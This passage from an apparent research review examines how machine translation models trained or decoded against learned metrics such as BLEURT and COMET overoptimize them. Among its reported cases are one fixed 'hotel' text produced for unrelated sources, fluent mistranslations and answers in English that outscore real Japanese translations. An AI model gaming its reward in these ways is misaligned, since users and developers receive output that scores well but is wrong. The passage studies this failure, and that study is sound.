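Here *q*(*y*) is the share of test sentences that receive output *y*. If all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy *H* is log₂ 3003, or 11.55. The BLEURT-trained system had an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to an even spread over about 96 different outputs. Both combinations raised it to 11.55, the same as for the human references. An entropy of 11.55 rules out the same output for many sources, but 3,003 different mistranslations would also score 11.55.

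More recent work supports both remedies. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a reward based only on COMET or its reference-free variant, CometKiwi, made BLEU scores fall rapidly, and that adding BLEU to the reward prevented this.

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) tested the likelihood term on a language model that translates from English. They looked for hallucinations, which are outputs with little or no connection to the source, using BLASER, a reference-free metric that rates how similar source and output are in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. They flagged every output that scored 2.5 or below, sampled 40 alternatives for each, and picked a better one. They trained the model on these pairs with a preference loss, which widens the gap in probability between the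 good and the bad translation, and a likelihood loss on the good one.

| Training | Flagged, average of five languages | Flagged, English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127% | 186 |
| Preference loss only | 3.556% | 83,836 |
| Likelihood loss only | 0.078% | 127 |
| Both | 0.005% | 2 |

Each language had about half a million test sentences. With the preference loss alone, hallucinations fell in four of the languages but rose sharply in Russian, where the model hallucinated on more than one sentence in six. A model can lower the preference loss by making the bad translation less probable without making the good one more probable, and the likelihood term prevents this. With both terms, hallucinations fell by 96 percent.

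Tang and colleagues used BLASER both to select the training pairs and to count hallucinations, so bias in the metric could inflate the reported reduction. A separate detector, which looks for repeated phrases, also showed a drop. But when they relaxed the threshold to count milder cases, the reduction shrank to 75 percent.

Developers can also repair the metric. Juraska and colleagues added training examples in which the "translation" is an unrelated reference of similar length, and gave them the worst possible score. Accuracy on such pairs rose from 81 to 99 percent. *HydraQE* (2026) still adds unrelated sentences to the training data of a speech translation metric for the same reason.

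Current metrics differ widely in how they score unrelated text. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that metrics gave to random sentences presented as translations. MetricX-24 gave them about −24 on a scale where −25 is worst, while xCOMET gave them 20 percent and the 2022 version of COMET 45 percent. However, random sentences are an easier test for a metric than optimization. The hotel text came from thousands of training steps that favored whatever raised the BLEURT score, and a metric can give a low score to every random sentence and still have a universal translation that nobody has found.

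### BLEURT training with human ratings

Two years before the hotel text, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, had asked whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or only teach a system to produce meaningless text that scores well. Their systems translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source they took ten candidates from beam search and used only the best and the worst, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ according to BLEURT:

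$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\right), \qquad m = \alpha\left(\text{BLEURT}(y^+)-\text{BLEURT}(y^-)\right)$$

Here *s* is the translation model's own score for a candidate. The loss is zero once the better candidate's score exceeds the other's by at least the margin *m*, which grows with the difference in BLEURT. They trained a second set of systems on smoothed BLEU for comparison.

| Source language | BLEURT: before | BLEURT: after BLEURT training | BLEU: before | BLEU: after BLEURT training |
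|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

The eight-point loss for Japanese would normally be a sign of serious damage. Shu and colleagues had crowd workers compare pairs of systems on 50 sentences per language, for every language except Romanian. Three workers judged each pair, mostly by comparing the translations with the reference, and the majority decided. The figures below combine the three languages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

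| Comparison | Adequacy: win / loss | Fluency: win / loss | Coverage: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against original | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
| BLEU-trained against original | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27% / 23% | 23% / 23% | 25% / 22% |

*Coverage* means how much of the source's content the translation retains. Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training clearly improves coverage and tends to improve adequacy, but the sample is too small to support this. With at most 150 sentences, winning 23 percent of the coverage comparisons and losing 17 percent means about 35 wins and 26 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. The BLEU-trained systems also had the same six-point lead in coverage over the original systems, and a larger lead in adequacy.

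The ratings show that nothing like the hotel text appeared. Even in Japanese, where BLEURT training changed about 12 words per sentence, the BLEURT-trained model won 26 percent of the adequacy comparisons and lost 29 percent. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than the original, 10 about the same and 5 worse.

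### Fewer hallucinations after training on BLEU

Training on a metric can make translations unrelated to their source less common. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English systems on medical text, then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training on smoothed BLEU, using four random samples per source. Like Müller and Sennrich, they tested the systems on four other subjects. Two native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

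One source sentence from the Koran warns against listening to those who deny the truth. The original system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner", where "dleugner" is a garbled form of *Ableugner*, the German word for deniers.

Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 35 to 29 percent in one system and from 33 to 26 percent in another that used label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence. Both reductions are statistically significant, with 500 judged translations per system. BLEU rose by less than a point on unfamiliar text and did not improve on medical text.

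Some of the reduction in hallucinations comes from outputs that are still inadequate but no longer fluent. The raters judged "Do not apply to dleugner" inadequate and not fluent, so by definition it no longer counts as a hallucination. Wang and Sennrich still consider it preferable to a complete hallucination, because it is at least an attempt to cover the source sentence.

They attribute the effect to *exposure bias*. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word of the reference from the correct preceding words. When it translates, it continues from its own words, which may be wrong. A model that relies too heavily on the preceding words will complete a bad beginning fluently while largely ignoring the source. Minimum risk training trains the model on its own output.

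To test this, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the correct translation with those it assigned to the words of a random medical sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the original model assigned about equal probabilities to the two. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favor of the correct translation.

If the explanation is right, a wider beam search should also make translations worse, because more bad beginnings are kept long enough to be completed. In the system with label smoothing, hallucinations rose from 27 percent with greedy decoding to 39 percent with a beam of 50. After minimum risk training, they rose from 24 to 32 percent. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later confirmed that wide beams reduce BLEU less after reward training, but they did not count hallucinations.

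### Differences in candidates, training length, direction and metric

These three studies fine-tuned systems on a metric and reached what look like opposite results.

| | Yan and colleagues, English–German | Shu and colleagues | Wang and Sennrich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | BLEURT-20 | BLEURT-Base | Smoothed BLEU |
| Direction | Out of English | Into English | Into English, on unfamiliar subjects |
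| Candidates per source | 12 from beam search | Best and worst of 10 from beam search | 4 random samples |
| Result | One text for unrelated sources | No collapse, ratings close to the original's | Fewer hallucinations |

The choice of candidates may matter, because training can reinforce a universal translation only if it appears among them. Yan and colleagues mention their reliance on beam search as a limitation, but they did not try other methods.

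Training length only partly explains why some systems produced a universal translation and others didn't. Shu and colleagues' systems typically converged within one or two passes over the training data. Yan and colleagues' English–German system reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750 steps, which is more than two passes, but their English–Chinese system collapsed in less than half a pass. In their BLEURT runs into English, the score stopped improving after only 100 to 550 steps, so the short training may be as much a result of the systems not finding a universal translation as a cause of it.

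Translation direction explains most of the conflict over BLEURT. Yan and colleagues' systems for translating into English did not collapse, even though they used the same version of BLEURT and the same training method that ruined English–German translation. Shu and colleagues tested only translation into English, so their results are compatible with the hotel text but don't show that training on BLEURT is safe for other target languages.

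The results differ from Wang and Sennrich's mainly because of the metric. Both their medical system and the hotel system could produce stock phrases from their training data. BLEU scores "Do not drive or use machines" near zero when the reference is a verse of the Koran, so training makes the sentence less probable. BLEURT, however, gives the hotel text more than 0.8 against almost any reference, so training makes that text more probable.

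## Human ratings of decoding with learned metrics, 2021 to 2024

MBR decoding chooses among a translation model's samples without changing the model. It can't make the model produce the same output for every source sentence, but it can select samples that a metric overrates, such as those with a wrong number or name. In three studies between 2021 and 2024, Google had professional translators mark errors in translations chosen this way to find out whether they were better overall. In the first two, MBR with the learned metric BLEURT beat beam search. In the third, decoding with a single learned metric generally did no better than greedy decoding.

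### BLEURT against beam search in 2021

Translation models often give good human translations a very low probability. In one German source sentence, an outbreak came *mit Ansage*, meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which the model gave a log-probability of −2.8. It gave the human translation, "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", −18.1. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues therefore tried choosing translations by estimated quality instead of probability (*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, 2021).

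They thought this could fail in several ways. The model's samples might be a poor substitute for human translations, or the metric might be unreliable when a bad sample is the reference. The highest-scoring outputs might also be unlike anything the metric was designed to judge. Scoring the chosen outputs against a human reference tests for the first two problems, but only human raters can test for the third.

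The model had 375 million parameters, and MBR chose among 1,000 samples per sentence. The utility metrics were BLEU, chrF, YiSi and two versions of BLEURT. YiSi compares words using their vectors from a language model and does not learn from human ratings. The developers of BLEURT v0.2 had added randomly paired sentences to its training data because samples include some very bad translations. Nine professional translators marked the errors.

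| Output | BLEU, English–German | BLEURT v0.2, English–German | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
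| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

For English–German, decoding with either version of BLEURT cut the error score by about a fifth compared with beam search, and no other utility metric gave a significant improvement. The output chosen with BLEURT v0.2 scored higher on BLEURT than the second human translation, but its error score was more than four times as high. For German–English, no method differed significantly from beam search, and the human translation scored worst because it contained critical errors.

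MBR with BLEU mostly chose translations close to those of beam search. The two sets of outputs had a BLEU of 77 when scored against each other, compared with 40 for beam search and MBR with BLEURT v0.2. The translations chosen with BLEURT had fewer major errors of several kinds. Wrong terminology for the context fell from 151 cases to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward style from 66 to 46 and omissions from 18 to 7.

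Measured by BLEURT, the pseudo-references were a better guide here than a single human reference. MBR used a thousand samples as pseudo-references and no human translation, and its output scored about 79 against either of two human translations. Choosing the sample closest to one human translation and scoring it against the other gave 77.4 or 77.9, depending on which translation was used to choose.

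### A weaker model and reference-free reranking

In a cheaper evaluation, also for English–German, three professional translators scored each translation from 0 to 6. The evaluation included a smaller model, with 93 million parameters, and *reranking* by two reference-free versions of COMET, which means scoring each candidate against the source alone and keeping the highest-scoring one.

| Model | Selection method | BLEU: beam search | BLEU: selected output | Rating: beam search | Rating: selected output |
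|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 34.3 | 25.4 | 4.47 | 4.67 |
| 93 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 32.2 | 21.8 | 4.31 | 3.55 |
| 375 million parameters | Reranking, COMET-QE 2020 | 34.3 | 20.1 | 4.47 | 4.05 |
| 375 million parameters | Reranking, COMET-QE 2021 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 4.47 | 3.44 |

With the smaller model, MBR raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, which on its own would look like a small improvement, but it lowered the human rating by three quarters of a point.

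MBR uses samples both as candidates and as pseudo-references, so Freitag and colleagues replaced the larger model's samples with the smaller model's in one role at a time. BLEURT fell from 79.0 to 76.2 when the smaller model supplied only the pseudo-references, and to 73.0 when it supplied only the candidates. Poor candidates therefore lowered BLEURT more than poor pseudo-references did.

Reranking with reference-free metrics failed even with the larger model. Each metric scored the translations it selected much higher than the beam search output, but some of those translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. MBR partly protects against this because it compares each candidate with the other samples, so an unrelated one gets a low average score, while a reference-free metric scores each candidate without that comparison.

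### Wider sampling in 2023

The second study used a model with 581 million parameters and kept BLEURT as the utility metric. Freitag and colleagues compared several ways of drawing 1,024 samples per sentence, and professional translators again marked the errors. In the English–German results with epsilon sampling, which were typical, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raised BLEURT but made the translations worse.

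| Language pair | BLEURT: beam search | BLEURT: temperature 1 | BLEURT: temperature 2 | MQM: beam search | MQM: temperature 1 | MQM: temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 74.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| German–English | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| English–Chinese | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 4.77 | 3.61 | 4.40 |
| Chinese–English | 65.8 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.61 | 3.02 | 3.38 |

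In all four language pairs, temperature 2 gave significantly worse translations than the lower temperature and lost 50 to 70 percent of the improvement over beam search. BLEURT nevertheless rose in three pairs and hardly changed in the fourth. Freitag and colleagues had included temperature 2 because it had the highest BLEURT score of all the settings they tried on English–German, but it was the worst of the six MBR versions that translators rated for that pair.

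Temperature changes how often the model draws its less likely words. Among the words that pass epsilon sampling's threshold of 0.02, it draws each in proportion to

$$p(\text{word})^{1/\tau}$$

where τ is the temperature. Suppose four words remain, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.02. At temperature 1, the model draws the last one 2.4 percent of the time. At temperature 2, it does so 9.1 percent of the time. If all 25 words of a sentence were like this, 45 percent of the samples would contain at least one such word at temperature 1, and 91 percent at temperature 2.

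The candidates are then more varied but worse on average. MBR selects only one, however, and variety makes it easier to find a candidate with a very high metric score. Some high-scoring candidates are unusually good translations, and others have errors that the metric does not detect.

A simple model shows how the score and the quality can move apart. Suppose that a candidate's metric score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ_q, and the metric's error has mean zero and standard deviation σ_e. For the best-scoring of *N* candidates,

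$$\text{expected score} = \mu + m_N\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{expected quality} = \mu + m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Here *m*_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.25 for 1,024 candidates. The numbers below are invented.

| Sampling | μ | σ_q | σ_e | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
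| Narrow | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Wide | −1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Wide sampling gives a higher metric score but lower translation quality, because the metric's errors vary more among unusual candidates and choosing the highest-scoring candidate favors large positive errors. In this sense, wider sampling increases the optimization pressure on the metric. The model leaves out the pseudo-references, which also change with the temperature.

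BLEURT detects severe translation errors. At temperature 2 without the 0.02 threshold, its score fell to 70 with nucleus sampling and to 45 with unrestricted sampling. With the threshold, the samples are good enough that BLEURT no longer reliably detects their errors.

One German sentence says that a security service is monitoring the curfew. With nucleus sampling, MBR chose "A security guard keeps watch over the premises", which is natural English but omits the curfew. Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 gave "A security guard supervises the curfew". In the examples that Freitag and colleagues examined, every major error contained at least one word or word piece with a probability under 0.02. Epsilon sampling's threshold would have excluded those translations. The same threshold applied at temperature 2, so the errors there must come from somewhat more likely words.

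Excluding improbable words does not always help, either. The second human translation of the English–German test set had far fewer errors than any machine output, although its average log-probability was −30.6, lower than the −20.5 of the temperature-2 output. Separating good unlikely translations from bad ones is difficult, and BLEURT did this less well at temperature 2.

### What a drop in BLEU means

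A drop in BLEU does not prove that translations got worse. When MBR at temperature 1 replaced beam search for English–German, BLEU fell from 37.1 to 34.7, but the translators found about a quarter less error. For English–Chinese, BLEU stayed at 29.6 while the error score fell by a similar proportion.

BLEU can fall whether human ratings improve or worsen. In the 2021 ratings, BLEURT-based MBR lowered BLEU by 8.9 points with the larger model and 10.4 with the smaller one, yet raters preferred the MBR output from the larger model and the original output from the smaller one. Reranking with the reference-free metrics lowered BLEU even further, and raters preferred the original output.

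A drop in BLEU is ambiguous because BLEU rewards the most common wording, which is the most likely to match the translator's. Beam search also favors common wording, so a method that chooses less common wording will lose BLEU points whether or not the new wording is right. A large drop is a good reason to have people read the output, but it doesn't show whether the translations are worse.

### Gemini and metric bias in 2024

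In the third study, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, as the translator. They drew 128 translations of each source using epsilon sampling and selected among them with different metrics. Professional translators marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

In human ratings, translations selected with a single metric did not generally beat those from greedy decoding, and in some cases they were significantly worse. Yet the selected translations scored higher both on the metric used to select them and on other learned metrics.

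That second result undermines the common precaution of optimizing one metric and reporting another, which works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) measured how much a gain on one metric carries over to others. They translated from English into German with a small multilingual model, drawing 256 samples per sentence. The table shows how each score changed compared with the same model's output without MBR.

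| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

Each metric's score rises most when that metric is the utility metric. CometKiwi, the reference-free relative of COMET, gains 4.9 points when COMET is the utility metric and 1.2 when BLEURT is. Some of these gains may be real improvements, but without human ratings nobody can tell how much of the 4.9 points comes from better translation and how much from a bias that COMET and CometKiwi share.

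Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied the same effect sentence by sentence. They use the term *metric interference* for optimizing and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. They first compared a large and a small version of the translation model Tower, both using greedy decoding. For more than 70 percent of English–Chinese sentences, the same version scored higher on both COMET and chrF.

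Then they compared greedy decoding with COMET-based MBR, using the same small model. COMET and chrF agreed on 63 percent of sentences. For about 33 percent, COMET scored the MBR output higher while chrF scored the greedy output higher. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

These shifts could mean that chrF misses real improvements. To check, Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores for another set of English–Chinese translations, and found a similar distortion when one of the systems had used COMET for MBR decoding. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX did not help. In comparisons involving that system across 11 language pairs, agreement with human preferences was 0.828 for COMET, 0.820 for xCOMET and 0.822 for MetricX.

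One proposed correction estimates the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not helped choose it. A regression model learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using output that no metric selected, and is then applied to the MBR output. In the main experiment, this raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons with the strongest systems and made no difference overall. When the model used only reference-based metrics as inputs and was trained on more systems, overall agreement reached 0.866. The correction can't remove all of the bias, because the metrics it relies on are partly biased too.

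Language models used as judges can also be overoptimized. When Pombal and colleagues used two such judges as utility metrics for Chinese–English translation, the outputs selected with each judge scored much higher on that judge, but their COMET and chrF scores fell.

### Why the gains disappeared

In one example from Kovacs and colleagues, an item that has not yet shipped in the source is out of stock in the chosen translation. The translation is fluent and sounds like something a shop would write, but it could lead a customer who only has to wait to order elsewhere.

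A metric could easily score the wrong sentence too high here. Both sentences explain why a parcel has not arrived, and being out of stock is a common reason for not shipping. If the metric mainly measures whether the sentences describe the same situation, the wrong one can be chosen because its wording scores slightly higher.

Kovacs and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier ones because current models are stronger. Earlier models made many fluency errors, and decoding with a learned metric removed enough of them to outweigh any loss of accuracy. Current language models are already fluent, so this decoding improves fluency less, and the accuracy losses outweigh the gain.

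MQM's error weights make this plausible. A mistranslation like "out of stock" would probably count as a major error, worth 5 points, while a slightly awkward phrase is a minor one, worth 1. If decoding removes one minor error from each of 80 of the 400 segments, 16 new major errors would cancel the gain. If the model is fluent enough to leave only 20 minor errors to remove, four new major errors would cancel it.

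The 2021 error counts partly support the explanation. Terminology and awkward style accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in major errors listed there, and a fluent language model might leave fewer such errors to remove. But mistranslations and omissions also fell, so decoding with BLEURT improved accuracy as well as wording in that study. The accuracy losses of 2024 therefore can't be explained simply as losses that were already present in 2021 but outweighed by gains in fluency.

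The smaller pool of samples is unlikely to be the whole reason. In the model above, reducing the pool from 1,024 candidates to 128 lowers *m*_N from about 3.25 to 2.6, which would shrink the gain from selection by only a fifth, other things being equal. The studies also differ in their metrics, language pairs and baselines, and none of them compared an old and a new model under the same conditions. In the 2021 result for the 93-million-parameter model, MBR did harm because the model was too weak. Learned metrics may therefore help most with models of middling quality, which produce decent candidates but still make many errors.

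Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, offer a mathematical reason for quality to rise and then fall under optimization. They define the *accuracy* of a system as its average score on a metric that compares each output with a reference or with the source. Its *naturalness* is how closely its translations, taken together, resemble text originally written in the target language. The best accuracy possible at a given level of naturalness *n* is

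$$A(n) = \max_{Q}\;\text{accuracy}(Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{naturalness}(Q)\ge n$$

where *Q* ranges over all possible translation systems. Requiring more naturalness leaves fewer systems to choose from, so *A*(*n*) can never increase with *n*. A poor system is far below this limit and can improve in both respects at once. A system near the limit has to give up one to gain more of the other, and under mild conditions the exchange gets steadily worse toward the extremes.

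Their example is the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

This would explain a system whose output becomes stilted as its metric score rises. The "out of stock" sentence has the opposite problem, since it reads naturally but is wrong. The theory defines accuracy as the metric's score, so an error that the metric doesn't detect counts as accurate. Both kinds of decline can occur, but the errors that Kovacs and colleagues emphasize come from flaws in the metric, and a better metric could in principle prevent them.

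The 2024 study tested only one translation model and had only one rater judge each item. Raters differ in strictness, sometimes greatly. The 2021 and 2023 studies both included the same second human translation of the German–English test set. The translators who rated it gave it an error score of 0.447 in the 2021 study and 1.26 in the 2023 study. Error scores are therefore comparable only within a study. Even within a study, a rater's strictness cancels out only if the same person judges every system's version of a segment.

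Noisy ratings make real gains harder to detect, so the failure to beat greedy decoding is weak evidence that decoding with a single metric has no benefit. The significant losses are harder to attribute to noise, and they show that the scores from other learned metrics were misleading in those cases.

### Combining several metrics

If different metrics miss different errors, using several at once should make it harder for one bad candidate to win. Their scores are on different scales, so Kovacs and colleagues combined ranks. Each metric orders all the candidates from best to worst, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average rank over the *K* metrics:

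$$y^{\text{ensemble}} = \underset{h\in H}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{rank}_k(h)$$

A reference-based metric ranks candidates by their average score against the pseudo-references, and a reference-free metric ranks them by their score against the source. The following invented ranks show how this might work for the shipping example.

| Candidate | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C | Average rank |
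|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item has not yet shipped | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| The item is out of stock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| The item not shipped yet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |

Metric A alone would choose "out of stock", but the ensemble chooses the correct translation. Using ranks also limits the influence of any one metric, because metric A can rank a candidate no higher than first, however inflated the score.

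In the human evaluation, ensembles did better than decoding with a single utility metric. This is encouraging, but single-metric decoding was a weak baseline, since it had often failed to beat greedy decoding. Averaging also can't remove a flaw that all the metrics share. If metrics B and C had also ranked "out of stock" first, the ensemble would have too. Ensembles need more compute because every metric has to score the candidates.

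Soetedjo and colleagues try to reduce the bias of a single metric instead. They arrange its scores in a matrix with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, then use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength. They keep only the strongest patterns, rebuild the matrix from them, and choose the candidate with the highest average score. They report substantial gains on other metrics, mainly when the utility is a learned metric.

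The method treats a metric's errors as noise, and some probably are. But if a metric slightly overrates "out of stock" against every pseudo-reference, the error is consistent, and the filter may well keep it. The reported gains are on automatic metrics, so it is unclear whether readers would find the translations better.

### Later evidence, 2025 and 2026

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) ran what appears to be the closest later test with human raters, in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They generated up to 1,024 translations per source with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. Four bilingual annotators scored English–Japanese output from 0 to 100, using 50 segments per model size. The human reference averaged 73.5.

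| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Ratings rose at every size, which seems to contradict both the 2024 result and the failure of reference-free reranking in 2021. The baseline accounts for at least part of the difference. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample at temperature 1, while the Google studies used greedy decoding or beam search as the baseline. A random sample contains mistakes that greedy decoding usually avoids, so some of the gain may come from avoiding bad samples.

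The largest model's gain of 5.2 points is also uncertain. If the difference between its two versions had a standard deviation of 20 points across segments, the 95 percent interval would extend about 5.5 points either way and include zero. The gains of 17 and 23 points for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models are well above that margin.

BLEU and chrF++ rose up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. Annotators rated translations chosen from 1,024 candidates much higher than single samples. They did not rate any pool sizes in between, so their ratings can't show whether quality peaked earlier, for example at 32 candidates.

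For English–Icelandic, where the models are weak, sampling more candidates clearly made the translations worse. In one example from Tan and colleagues, the best CometKiwi score rose from 0.30 with one sample to 0.80 with 1,024, but the selected translation was almost entirely in Chinese. BLEU and chrF++ scores dropped for every model except the largest, while scores on all the learned metrics kept rising.

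The number of candidates matters in practice because reranking is now routine. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the best systems in recent WMT competitions have used it, either to choose their output or to build training data. To save time, they generate candidates eight at a time and stop once the best score has settled. They compared this with always generating 512 candidates, scoring the translations with a separate language model prompted to mark errors. The scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The results below are for the fastest of the three settings in their main results.

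| Translation model | Reranking with CometKiwi: all 512 | Reranking with CometKiwi: stopping early | MBR with COMET: all 512 | MBR with COMET: stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 | −2.37 | −2.03 | −1.79 | −1.78 |
| TranslateGemma | −3.12 | −2.98 | −3.14 | −3.16 |
| Qwen3 | −7.91 | −8.10 | −7.82 | −8.03 |

Stopping early lowered the CometKiwi score of the chosen translations for all three models. But for Hy-MT2 and TranslateGemma, which are specialized for translation, the judge rated those translations slightly better, and chrF++ rose by about a point. This would be expected if the last few hundred candidates mainly added errors that CometKiwi doesn't detect. MBR with COMET shows no such effect, perhaps because comparing each candidate with the other samples limits which one is chosen. For Qwen3, a general-purpose model with much worse scores, the extra candidates helped under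 both methods.

The differences are small, and they were measured with an automatic metric. Human ratings at several pool sizes, with greedy decoding as the baseline, would show more directly where extra candidates stop helping.

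## Language models trained on learned metrics: wrong language, copying and repetition

Training on a metric changes what a model produces, whereas reranking can only choose among translations it already produces. Since 2025, several groups have trained large language models this way. Many of the failures they describe would be obvious to any reader: answers in the wrong language, untranslated source sentences, and repetition.

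### Comparing translations within a group

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Like Donato and colleagues' method, it compares each translation only with others of the same source. If a group of *G* translations, for example eight, has rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the *advantage* of translation *k* is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

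Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. The full objective also limits how far the model can move:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_k A_k,\;\text{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\right)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{start}}), \qquad \rho_k=\frac{p_\theta(y_k|x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_k|x)}$$

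The ratio ρₖ compares a translation's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good translation by more than 20 percent in one round brings no further gain. The last term penalizes distance from the model as it was before reward training. Google's likelihood term had a similar purpose in 2016, but it pulled the model toward human translations rather than its own earlier output.

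Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards. Four translations with rewards of −2, −3, −3 and −4 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do four with rewards of −2.9, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1. If all the translations in a group are about equally good, the small differences that remain may reflect only the metric's quirks, but they affect training as much as large differences would.

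Rare outputs can benefit the most. When seven of eight translations have the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, however small its lead. Training therefore makes answers in the wrong language more common even if they appear only occasionally and score only slightly higher than the real translations.

### A readability reward and answers in English

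Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small language models to translate English into accurate, easy-to-read Japanese and Chinese. They used Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters for both languages, and added a third model, Sarashina, for Japanese. The reward was the sum of two scores, BLEURT for accuracy and a readability score (jReadability for Japanese, TRank for Chinese).

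In one example, the Llama model had to translate an English sentence about technology and working from home into easy Japanese. After GRPO training, it answered in simple English: "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This answer scored 0.99 for Japanese readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation from a model trained with the proposed fix scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT, so the English answer had the higher total, 1.56 compared with 1.09.

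The readability score caused this failure, and BLEURT counted against it, though too weakly. Ichihara and colleagues trace the problem to the difference in spread between the two scores. For rewards that vary independently, they prove that the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i* and *K* the number of rewards. If one reward has a standard deviation of 5 and the other of 1, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20, so training almost ignores the second. During training on Japanese, readability varied more than BLEURT throughout.

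Their method, MO-GRPO (for "multi-objective"), normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_k^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(y_k)-\text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

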